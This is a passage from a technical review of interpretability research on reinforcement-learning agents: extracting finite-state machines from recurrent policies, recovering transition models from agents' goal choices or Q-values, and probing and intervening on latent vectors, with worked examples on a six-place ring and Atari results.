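Here δ and π are parts of the trained network. Koul and colleagues run the agent, record its features and memory vectors, and train a quantised bottleneck network on each of the two recordings. This is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle layer:

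b(x) = D(round(E(x)))

The encoder E turns the vector x into a list of numbers between −1 and 1. Each number is then rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder D reconstructs x from the rounded list. On the six-place ring, two visits to place 3 might give slightly different memory vectors, which the encoder turns into (0.93, −0.12) and (0.88, 0.07). Both round to (1, 0), so both visits get the same code.

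Rounding makes training harder because a small change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is usually zero. The researchers therefore calculated gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged. They also replaced the usual tanh function, which is steep near zero and so produces few zeros, with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat near zero.

They then insert the two autoencoders into the original network, so that features and memory pass through them at every step. With perfect reconstruction, the agent would behave as before. If its behavior changes, they fine-tune the combined network until it gives each action about the same probability as the original did. In that case, the resulting machine describes a slightly altered agent.

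Finally, they run the quantised agent and record each memory code, the feature code that followed, the next memory code and the action. The distinct memory codes become states, the distinct feature codes become inputs, and a table lists the next state for each combination of state and input. A standard algorithm merges states that lead to the same actions whatever inputs follow. This is like partition refinement, except that it first groups states by action instead of colour. The researchers also merge inputs that have the same effect in every state.

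### Tests with known answers

The first test was Mode Counter, a family of small environments that are always in one of four hidden modes. The agent has to choose the action that matches the current mode. In the version called Amnesia, the agent can work out the mode from the current observation alone. In Blind, the observations are useless, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, it has to use both observations and counting.

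Koul and colleagues knew the smallest correct machine for each version, and their method found it in 11 of 12 runs. In one Tracker run, minimisation reduced the machine from 85 states to the correct 10. The one failed run, also on Tracker, used the smallest bottlenecks and ended with 50 states and 98% accuracy. Each bottleneck worked perfectly when inserted alone, so the drop in accuracy came from their combined errors.

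The second test used the Tomita grammars, seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. One, for instance, rejects any string with three 0s in a row. With the larger of two bottlenecks, the machines for six grammars had between 14 and 316 states before minimising and between 2 and 5 afterwards, and all six were perfectly accurate. The remaining grammar accepts a string if the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough for this rule. The trained network was only 99% accurate, though, and its machine still had 11 states after minimising, so a network's rare mistakes can add more states than the rule itself needs.

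### Six Atari games

For Atari, nobody knew in advance what the machines should look like. Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes per game, and the ranges in this table cover all four:

| Game | Original score | Score after quantising | States before minimising | States after | Inputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
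| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The scores include fine-tuning where the researchers used it. Four games kept all or nearly all of their score. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The quantised agent failed to press it and ran out of time. Such moments are rare in the recordings, so an autoencoder can reconstruct them badly and still have a low average error.

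The Bowling and Freeway machines have a single input, so the action depends only on how many steps have passed. The Freeway agent moves up at every step. The Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice from watching the agent play.

In Pong, each input leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the machine amounts to a list of rules that map what is on the screen to an action. It needs no memory but still has three states, because each state of a Moore machine has one fixed action and the agent has three actions.

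### What the machine leaves out

Suppose an agent on the ring always moves clockwise. Its memory may still record which of the six places it is in, and quantising may give each place its own code. But every state has the output "clockwise", so no sequence of colours can lead to a different action. Minimising therefore merges all six states into one.

Without minimisation, the machine would keep its six states but still not match the ring's latent graph. An edge in the latent graph shows where an action leads. In a Moore machine, the state already determines the action, and an edge shows how the memory changes when an observation arrives. The clockwise agent's machine would be a loop of six edges, without the ring's six anticlockwise edges.

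The Atari results therefore don't contradict the 2023 claim. Koul and colleagues extracted their machines from agents not designed to contain a graph, but the machines represent the agents' decision rules rather than the environment.

### The dispute over minimising

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), from the same research group, argued in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimising also makes the decision rules harder to understand. In a minimised Pong machine, they found that the frames leading into a single state showed quite different situations. The algorithm had merged these situations because doing so preserved the actions, and it takes no account of what they mean to a person.

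Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine and simplify only how it is drawn. They replace each unbranched chain of states with one arrow labeled with the chain's length, unroll loops that the agent goes round only once per visit, and merge parallel arrows between two states. They also collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. If the clockwise agent's memory tracks all six places, the result would be a loop labeled six, so the size of the ring would still be visible.

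One Pong machine with 384 states had a single decision point, which the agent reached once per round. To see what the decision depended on, the researchers compared the frames that led to different branches and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference. The frames were almost identical. The ball starts from a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each.

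To test whether such decisions mattered, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the agent down the most common branch instead. They kept each removal that didn't lower the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including 102 in one Space Invaders machine. The pruned agents played a fixed sequence of actions and ignored the screen. Agents trained with a different learning algorithm gave the same result.

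Pruning changes what the agent does, so it shows which observations the agent could do without, not which ones it uses. Pruning also depends on the games being deterministic. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole from random starting positions, two decision points remained, and both made sense in terms of the pole's speed and angle. In one Lunar Lander machine, 184 of 195 decision points remained, too many to describe briefly.

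Koul and colleagues report that the Pong agent needs the screen but no memory, whereas Danesh and colleagues found that it can do without the screen. These findings can both be true if every game unfolds in the same way, because the screen then shows how much time has passed, and the time determines what is on the screen. We can't tell from either result what the network would do if the ball came from somewhere new.

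The transition table has the same gap. One Pong machine had 383 states and 373 inputs before minimising, so its table has 142,859 cells, and each step of play fills at most one. The minimising algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite was designed for tables with blanks, and it can merge two states if their recorded entries don't conflict. Some of the reduction from 383 states to three may therefore come from cells left blank because those situations never occurred.

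A minimised machine is a reasonable tool for questions such as whether an agent needs memory to maintain its score. The full machine is better for studying what the agent distinguishes.

### Learning an automaton by queries

Another approach queries the network instead of sorting its vectors. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies the L\* algorithm to networks that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the teacher accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a sequence on which it fails.

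Suppose a network reads a series of moves that begins at green on the ring and accepts it if the moves also end at green. L\* first finds that the network accepts the empty sequence and rejects a single move in either direction, so it proposes two states, "green" and "not green". Since a clockwise move followed by an anticlockwise one ends at green, the proposed automaton has an anticlockwise edge from "not green" to "green". It therefore accepts two anticlockwise moves, but the network rejects them because they end at place 4. L\* uses this counterexample to add a test that follows each state with an extra anticlockwise move. The test separates place 1 from place 5, and further counterexamples add states until the automaton has one for each of the six places.

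L\* finds every place here because the network's answers to its queries depend on the agent's exact location. If the queries returned only the clockwise agent's next action, L\* would stop at one state.

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the sequence. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's vectors into regions. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the program runs the network on it to see which is right. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* gets a counterexample, and if the regions were too coarse, the program splits one of them. Every state in the automaton that L\* returns therefore has a specific sequence that justifies it. But even when the two automata agree, both may differ from the network on a sequence that was never checked against it.

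The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. On networks that had learned random ten-state automata, the automata it extracted usually had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on more than 99% of test sequences. An older method that cuts each dimension of the vector into equal intervals couldn't finish within 1,000 seconds on these networks, and its automata often had over 60,000 states.

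It also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net". The extraction itself failed. L\* ran out of time after reaching 134 states, and its automaton was hardly better than chance on the training examples. L\* has no tolerance for noise, so it tries to reproduce every irregularity in the network.

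### Controllers that a program can check

Researchers in formal verification instead extract machines to prove properties of an agent, such as that it will enter a dangerous state with a probability of at most 10%. This is very hard to prove for a recurrent network, but a finite-state controller is easier to check. It has a finite set of memory nodes, and the current node and observation determine the probabilities of each action and of the next node.

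Combining a controller with a known environment gives a Markov chain, a graph with fixed transition probabilities and no choices left. The two-state patrol machine on the ring gives a chain with 12 combinations of place and memory node, and a program called a model checker can use this chain to calculate how likely any event is. Researchers have to supply the environment's graph for this calculation.

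Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, used bottleneck insertion to extract such controllers. If a controller fails the check, the model checker identifies the critical states, and the researchers look at how evenly the controller spreads probability over the actions there. An even spread suggests that the network does not clearly favor any action, so they train it further on those situations. An uneven spread suggests that the controller has too few memory nodes to imitate the network, so they extract a larger one. Adding nodes raised the probability of meeting the requirement, but checking took longer and the gains eventually became small.

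*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, the most recent system of this kind. Lexpop trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, extracts a controller from it, and computes the controller's exact value with the model checker Storm. Both extraction methods use only the network's observations and actions, not its memory vectors.

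One method, Alergia, merges histories much as Muškardin and colleagues' algorithm does, but it compares the agent's future actions instead of its future observations. The other method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the agent's network using a fixed number of memory nodes. Running this second network once for every combination of node and observation gives the controller. Fixing the number of nodes avoids the huge number of possible codes in bottleneck insertion, where 64 units with three levels each allow about 3.4 × 10³⁰.

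Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with Saynt, a leading solver that works directly from the model of the environment and had 30 minutes per problem. Higher values are better, and in the last three rows they are probabilities of success:

| Environment | States | Saynt | Trained network | Alergia controller (nodes) | SIG controller (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
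| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The controllers lost little of the networks' performance and did better than Saynt on the five largest problems. Three memory nodes were enough even in the environment with 520,000 states. The values for the networks are estimates from simulations, while those for the controllers are exact. The guarantee covers only the controller, so it doesn't apply if somebody deploys the original network.

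Extraction was harder when one controller had to handle a family of environments and was judged by its value in the worst one. On the avoid-large family, the gap between network and controller grew as the network improved. The gap disappeared when the researchers let the imitating network use continuous memory, so the limited number of nodes had caused it. Lexpop still did far better than the earlier method rfPG on the largest family, where the worst-case value was −87 for Lexpop with SIG and −2,114 for rfPG, but rfPG did better on small families.

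### Proofs for small controllers

In simple settings, researchers can now prove that an extracted machine is correct. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read and write symbols on a grid, one cell at a time. The training data included an expert program's observations and actions, but not its internal states. For binary addition, 25 recordings with numbers of up to three digits were enough to train controllers that passed tests with 5,000-digit numbers.

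To extract a machine, the researchers connect all memory vectors within distance ε of each other, and each connected group becomes a state. If a state has two different successors for the same symbol, they merge the successors. If merging leads to a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. In the example they plot, the graph stopped changing after 23 recorded runs.

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that extracted controllers match the expert on inputs of any length, for arithmetic and for a program that can simulate any Turing machine. Testing alone could not have established this. They built a faulty adding machine that agrees with the expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. Extending the result to the neural network requires assuming that no further run would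 change the extracted graph.

These conditions are favourable because the symbols come from a finite list, the expert is a finite-state machine, and the researchers knew which program they had to match. Usually, none of this is true for an agent that learns from camera images.

### Signs of a failed extraction

As researchers record more runs, the number of distinct states should level off, as it did for Papazov and colleagues. But in Atari games with random elements, Danesh and colleagues found that most states appeared in only one episode. They suggest that their quantising may be inadequate, or that the network may have memorised many separate routines and uses whichever fits best. The count can also keep growing because no finite machine is correct. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to check whether brackets balance, which requires counting without limit, and each new counterexample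 added one more level of nesting to the automaton.

A fall in score after quantising shows that the codes have lost something the agent needs. The Breakout agent's score fell from 773 to between 25 and 85 immediately after quantising, and fine-tuning brought it back to only about half of the original. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that nothing was lost, since the pruned Pong agent also scored 21 while ignoring the screen.

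Missing transitions may go unnoticed until the machine runs in new situations. In Lunar Lander, one full machine scored 205 and its minimised version only 147. Exact minimisation would not change the agent's behaviour, so the score probably fell because random starts led to combinations of state and input missing from the recordings. Papazov and colleagues leave the transitions for such combinations undefined. SIG fills in every transition, but for combinations that never occurred in training, it relies on the imitating network's extrapolation.

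## Recovering transitions by querying the agent

An agent that accepts different goals reveals more about the six-place ring than one that always moves clockwise. The first agent's choices depend on where its actions lead, so whoever sets its goals can infer the transitions from those choices without looking at a latent vector.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can recover transitions by querying any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its design or training. The paper's algorithm estimates P(next state | state, action) from the agent's choices alone.

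### Offering a choice between two goals

Suppose the ring has slippage, so that a clockwise move from place 1 reaches place 2 with probability 0.9. To recover this number, a researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Move clockwise now. Then make ten clockwise moves from place 1, returning there each time, and land at place 2 at most k times.
- Move anticlockwise now. Then make the same ten tries, but land at place 2 more than k times.

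The opening move only serves to show which option the agent has chosen. A capable agent picks the option that is more likely to succeed. The researcher starts with k = 0 and raises it until the opening move changes:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Anticlockwise |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Anticlockwise |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Clockwise |

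The change comes at k = 9, which is the median number of successes. Dividing by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.9. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half, which gives 0.85.)

The researcher needs only the agent's first move, so the agent never has to carry out the tries. The researcher fills in the whole transition table by repeating the procedure for every combination of place, action and next place. The ring has 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 combinations. With 50 tries, each combination takes up to 51 queries if the researcher checks every k, or about six if each query halves the remaining range of k.

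The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the true state and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best any agent could achieve. δ is the failure rate, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent has to complete in order. Each try counts as two subgoals (making the move from the right place and getting the required result) and the opening move counts as one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The theorem assumes competence on all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small family of them.

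### How large the error can be

The estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, which allows 50 tries, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could therefore reveals a good deal about the transition probability, because it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 8 in the table, 0.26 is less than half of 0.74, so the agent must still move anticlockwise. At k = 9 it could make either move, so the estimate will be 0.9 or 1.

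If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, and the researcher recovers the original ring's twelve edges exactly. Rare outcomes are harder to recover. On the slippery ring, a clockwise move from place 1 reaches place 4 with probability 0.009. This most likely never happens in 50 tries, so a perfect agent already prefers "at most 0 times", the estimate is 0, and the recovered graph would lack that edge.

Goals that concern only the next step reveal much less. If an agent at place 1 moves clockwise when its goal is to be at place 2 next, this shows only that clockwise is at least as likely to work as anticlockwise. That would be true whether both actions always led to place 2 or neither ever did. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices put no limit on any single transition probability if all its goals are immediate, so the recovery depends on goals with several steps.

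They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced these errors to 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

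All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the algorithm still worked well on average. The agents planned with an explicit transition model that the algorithm couldn't access, so the experiment is a fair test of the recovery. But it doesn't show that a network trained without a model would be competent enough for the method to work.

### Checking one transition at a time

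The competence assumption is hard to check, because δ compares the agent with the best possible one, and finding the best possible agent requires knowing the environment. The assumption is also very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any fixed failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent that bases its choices only on the goal and the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore ask which individual transitions an agent's behaviour gets right.

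Their queries offer a choice between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. The second is more likely when P is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). With nine tries, for example, the choices show whether P is above or below 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For transitions that pass their check, the error is at most

( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is the number of tries. For P = 0.5 and 50 tries, the two bounds compare as follows:

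| Failure rate δ | Bound from Richens and colleagues | Bound from Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.100 |

The new bound is much tighter for a nearly perfect agent but looser at δ = 0.2. Richens and colleagues give a second bound for small δ, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n when δ is zero, so the improvement is smaller than it appears in the table.

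The check takes the true transition probability as an input and certifies the transition if that probability fits the agent's choices. It is therefore suited to auditing an agent in a known environment, such as a simulator, rather than mapping a new one. In the main experiment, the error for certified transitions fell as the goals got deeper, while the error for uncertified ones stayed high. This pattern is partly built into the method, because a filter that selects for agreement with the truth will tend to produce it.

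A test in a maze with 625 states is more informative. Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent found near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The certificates helped predict where its plans would work.

They also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, we can construct a wrong model in which the same behaviour looks competent. Suppose an agent at place 1 moves clockwise when its goal is to be at place 6 next. This is a mistake on the real ring, but it would be correct if the two directions were swapped at place 1. We can't tell from the move whether the agent has learned the wrong layout or chosen badly despite knowing the right one.

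### Working backwards from values

Many agents compute more than a choice. For each action, they estimate a Q-value, the total future reward to expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover transitions from these numbers. For a goal g, accurate Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g)

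M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ × V(s′, g)

Here r is the reward for arriving at s′, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of continuing from s′, which is zero if the episode ends there. Q-learning, a standard training method, adjusts Q to fit the transitions the agent experiences. In P-learning, Letcher and colleagues instead hold Q fixed and adjust P until the two sides of the equation match. This method needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward for each goal.

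Different transition models can give the same values, a problem known as value equivalence. Take the ring without slippage, with a reward of 1 for reaching place 6, after which the episode ends, and γ = 0.9. M is then 0.9 to the power of the distance from the goal:

| Place | M with the goal at place 6 | M with the goal at place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
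| 4 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 |

With only the first goal, places 1 and 5 have the same value, and so do places 2 and 4. Both moves from place 3 have a Q-value of 0.81, so we can't tell from the values which one leads to place 2 and which to place 4. Each of the eight edges into these four places could lead to either place in its pair, so 2⁸ = 256 deterministic graphs fit the values equally well.

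P-learning returns a model even when the values don't determine one. Letcher and colleagues prove that the basic version converges to the fitting model closest to its starting estimate. If it starts by giving all six places a probability of 1/6, it ends up giving each place about 0.16 for a move from place 3. These numbers don't add up to 1, but they reproduce the Q-value of 0.81 exactly.

The second goal breaks every tie. A clockwise move from place 1 has Q-values of 0.81 and 0.9 for the two goals, and only place 2 has that pair in the table. Matching pairs this way recovers all twelve edges. Small errors don't change the result, since estimates of 0.80 and 0.88 would still be closest to place 2.

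If moves always work, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because a tie requires an exact coincidence. Small random differences in the reward at each place would remove the ring's ties. When moves are random, each Q-value is an average over several possible destinations, and each goal gives only one equation for all their probabilities. In general, recovering these probabilities takes as many goals as there are states. If we know that an action can lead only to N particular states, N − 1 suitable goals are enough. Training the agent on one goal with many discount factors or policies is not a general substitute for more goals.

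### Rooms, an arm and a car

Letcher and colleagues trained their agents with a form of Q-learning and no explicit transition model, so their experiments are closer to the case of ordinary model-free agents than the experiments on agents with planners. The tests in a finite environment used FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells. To test a recovered model, they trained a new policy entirely inside it and measured its reward in the real environment, on goals the original agent had not trained on.

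| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves always work | 1 | Every transition correct |
| Wind turns half the moves by 90 degrees | 4 | Reward within about 1% of the optimum |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Reward within about 0.1% of the optimum |

The general theory requires 68 goals for the teleporting version, so 20 was better than expected. Two additions made extraction somewhat easier in the other versions. In the first version, the researchers added random differences to the rewards, which rules out ties. In the windy one, they gave the extraction program the information that each move ends in the same cell or a neighbouring one.

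Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose angles and speeds vary continuously. The agent trained on four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. One likely reason is that P-learning compares the agent's values with each other, so errors that affect neighbouring states in the same way partly cancel. Policies trained inside the model were close to optimal on three new goals, including a target speed for the joints, although none of the agent's training rewards had depended on speed.

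Across 42 network sizes, the Reacher agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This fits the idea that competence and knowledge of transitions go together, though all the agents had the same four goals and differed mainly in size.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The model extracted from an agent trained on four target positions had an error of 0.0067. A second model, extracted from an agent trained on four target speeds, was so similar that the two were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. The shared error could also come from the extraction method, which used the same kind of network both times and initially predicted almost no change.

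For Reacher and MountainCar, the result is a function that predicts the next angles, positions and speeds. Only the FourRooms models are graphs, and the researchers supplied the 68 nodes. They have not tested P-learning on very large finite environments.

### Information that nobody stored as a graph

When Richens and colleagues say that capable agents "contain" world models, they mean that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices. They state that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. The probabilities could be recoverable even if the agent didn't store any of the graph's edges.

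For example, suppose an agent on the ring consists only of a table of Q-values for the goals at places 6 and 1. With six places, two actions and two goals, the table has 24 numbers, none of which records where a move leads. A researcher has to compare the entries to recover the twelve edges, whereas the agent only looks up which action has the higher value and takes it.

The difference matters if a wall goes up between places 6 and 1. Unlike an agent that plans on a graph, the agent with the table has no edges to delete. It still has a value of 1 for moving anticlockwise from place 1 towards place 6, so it keeps walking into the wall until further training changes the values in its table. P-learning would return a good map of the old ring from this table, but the agent couldn't use that map to find a detour.

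A neural network computes its choices from its weights and latent vectors, so these must contain the information that determines the transitions. But that information may be spread across the whole calculation, with no part that corresponds to an edge. Finding out whether the network represents a state separately, and whether its decisions depend on that representation, requires examining its internals, for example with probes.

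The opposite error can occur when an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, because its choices may then conceal what it knows. Richens and colleagues point out that probing might succeed in such cases where their algorithm fails. They also show that if the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is correct, the same queries recover that model instead of the real environment. A researcher who doesn't know the environment can't tell from the recovered table alone which of the two it describes.

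### When the agent sees only colours

All three papers assume that the agent sees the true state. Each goal in the first algorithm specifies a place, and P-learning matches values against a list of places. That list isn't available in an aliased environment. So although P-learning recovers the environment's transitions from agents not designed around a graph, it doesn't overturn the 2023 claim, which concerns aliased observations and latent vectors.

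Suppose the agent on the original ring sees only colours, and the researcher can phrase goals only in colours. The researcher might ask for ten clockwise moves from red, with either at most k or more than k of them leading to blue. A capable agent can achieve the first option by using place 5 every time and never seeing blue, or the second by using place 1 and seeing blue every time. Both options are certain to succeed for every k from 0 to 9, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Its opening move could change at any k, and the estimate could be anything from 0 to 1. The method doesn't even recover the three-colour graph's probability of 2/3.

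Treating the whole history as the state doesn't solve this, because the algorithm has to return to the same state for every try and a history never repeats. Belief states can repeat, but some don't. Once an agent on the ring has found its location, it can't return to the belief {1, 3, 5}, which violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.

P-learning has a related problem. Suppose the goal is green. The Q-value for moving clockwise from red is 0.81 at places 1 and 3, and 1 at place 5, so there is no single value for red to match. If the agent visits the three places equally often, the average is about 0.873. The three-colour graph gives the same value, 2/3 × 0.81 + 1/3 × 1, if blue is worth 0.81 and green is worth 1, so averaging by colour fits the misleading graph exactly.

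A recurrent agent's separate values would contain more information. With the goal at green, each place on the ring has its own pair of Q-values for clockwise and anticlockwise moves:

| Place | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In principle, one could group histories by these pairs and count the transitions between groups. Q-values have a fixed meaning, unlike the coordinates of a latent vector. But this calculation assumes a perfect agent on a tiny ring. A trained agent's values would vary between visits to the same place, so the grouping would need a tolerance, and in a larger environment many places could share nearly the same values.

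Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden states to be equally flexible under partial observation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, addresses that case. Any extension to partial observation depends on what the goals can refer to. Goals that refer to hidden places could distinguish even places with identical observable futures, but only if the person writing the goals already knows which places exist.

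## Probing and intervening on latent vectors

An agent's choices can reveal what it has learned about the ring without showing where in the network this knowledge is. Researchers can look for it in the latent vectors with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity, such as the agent's position, from those vectors. A probe can show whether the network tracks a particular quantity even when nobody can extract a graph. But researchers have to choose the quantity in advance, and they need examples where they already know its value.

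### What a probe can read

To train a probe on the six-place ring, a researcher freezes the agent's network, records its latent vectors during some walks, and labels each vector with the agent's true place. A linear probe computes a score for every place k,

score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

and picks the place with the highest score. Here h is the latent vector, and training adjusts only the probe's weights w and b. For a quantity such as speed, the probe needs only one score, which serves as its prediction. Researchers usually report the result as

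R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may compute part of that information itself. Suppose an agent starts at place 6 and its vector holds only a count, its clockwise moves minus its anticlockwise ones. Counts of 1, 7 and 13 all mean place 1. A linear probe can't learn this pattern because its scores rise or fall steadily with the count. A nonlinear probe can learn it, at least for counts in its training data, but its success wouldn't show that the agent's own network treats counts of 1 and 7 as the same place.

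A probe can also score high because the test's answers are easy to guess. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) uses probes to predict the layout of a maze's walls from a model's memory. In the smaller mazes, a constant prediction is 80.8% accurate. In the larger ones, the models barely did better than a baseline without memory.

Researchers compare a probe with several controls. In one, they shuffle the labels among the vectors and retrain the probe. If it still does well, the score doesn't come from information in the vectors. In another, they give the probe the current observation instead of the latent vector to test whether it can read the quantity from the observation alone.

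The most important control for memory is an untrained network with the same design. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes old observations into its vector, so a probe may be able to recover them. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports that agents with frozen recurrent networks solved the partially observed tasks it tested, because their other layers learned to use these networks as memory. If a probe can read the agent's location from a trained network, training explains that success only if the probe does worse on the untrained one.

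### Changing the vector

A network may not use a quantity that a probe can read. Suppose one number in the latent vector records where the agent started, but every later calculation gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could read the starting position perfectly, even though the number has no effect on the network's predictions or actions.

An intervention tests for such an effect. The usual method moves the vector along the probe's direction,

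h′ = h + α × w/‖w‖

where α sets the size of the change, and then lets the network continue from h′. On the ring, adding the direction for place 3 should make the network predict the colours around place 3.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recurrent world models. A single change to the hidden state must produce the whole intended sequence of later predictions, not just alter the next output. The result must also differ from the results of no change, a random change, and a change aimed at the wrong target.

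### Game objects in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes and interventions to two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS predicts image tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang recorded internal vectors for 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the game's memory. These are the R² values for Breakout, using the best layer of each model:

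| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
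| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not very informative, because a probe does just as well on raw pixels. The ball is a better test, but the controls make the contrast look larger than it is. A probe that ignored its input would score about 0, so scores far below 0 suggest that the control probes overfitted. Comparing 0.85 with 0 is therefore fairer than comparing it with −1.21.

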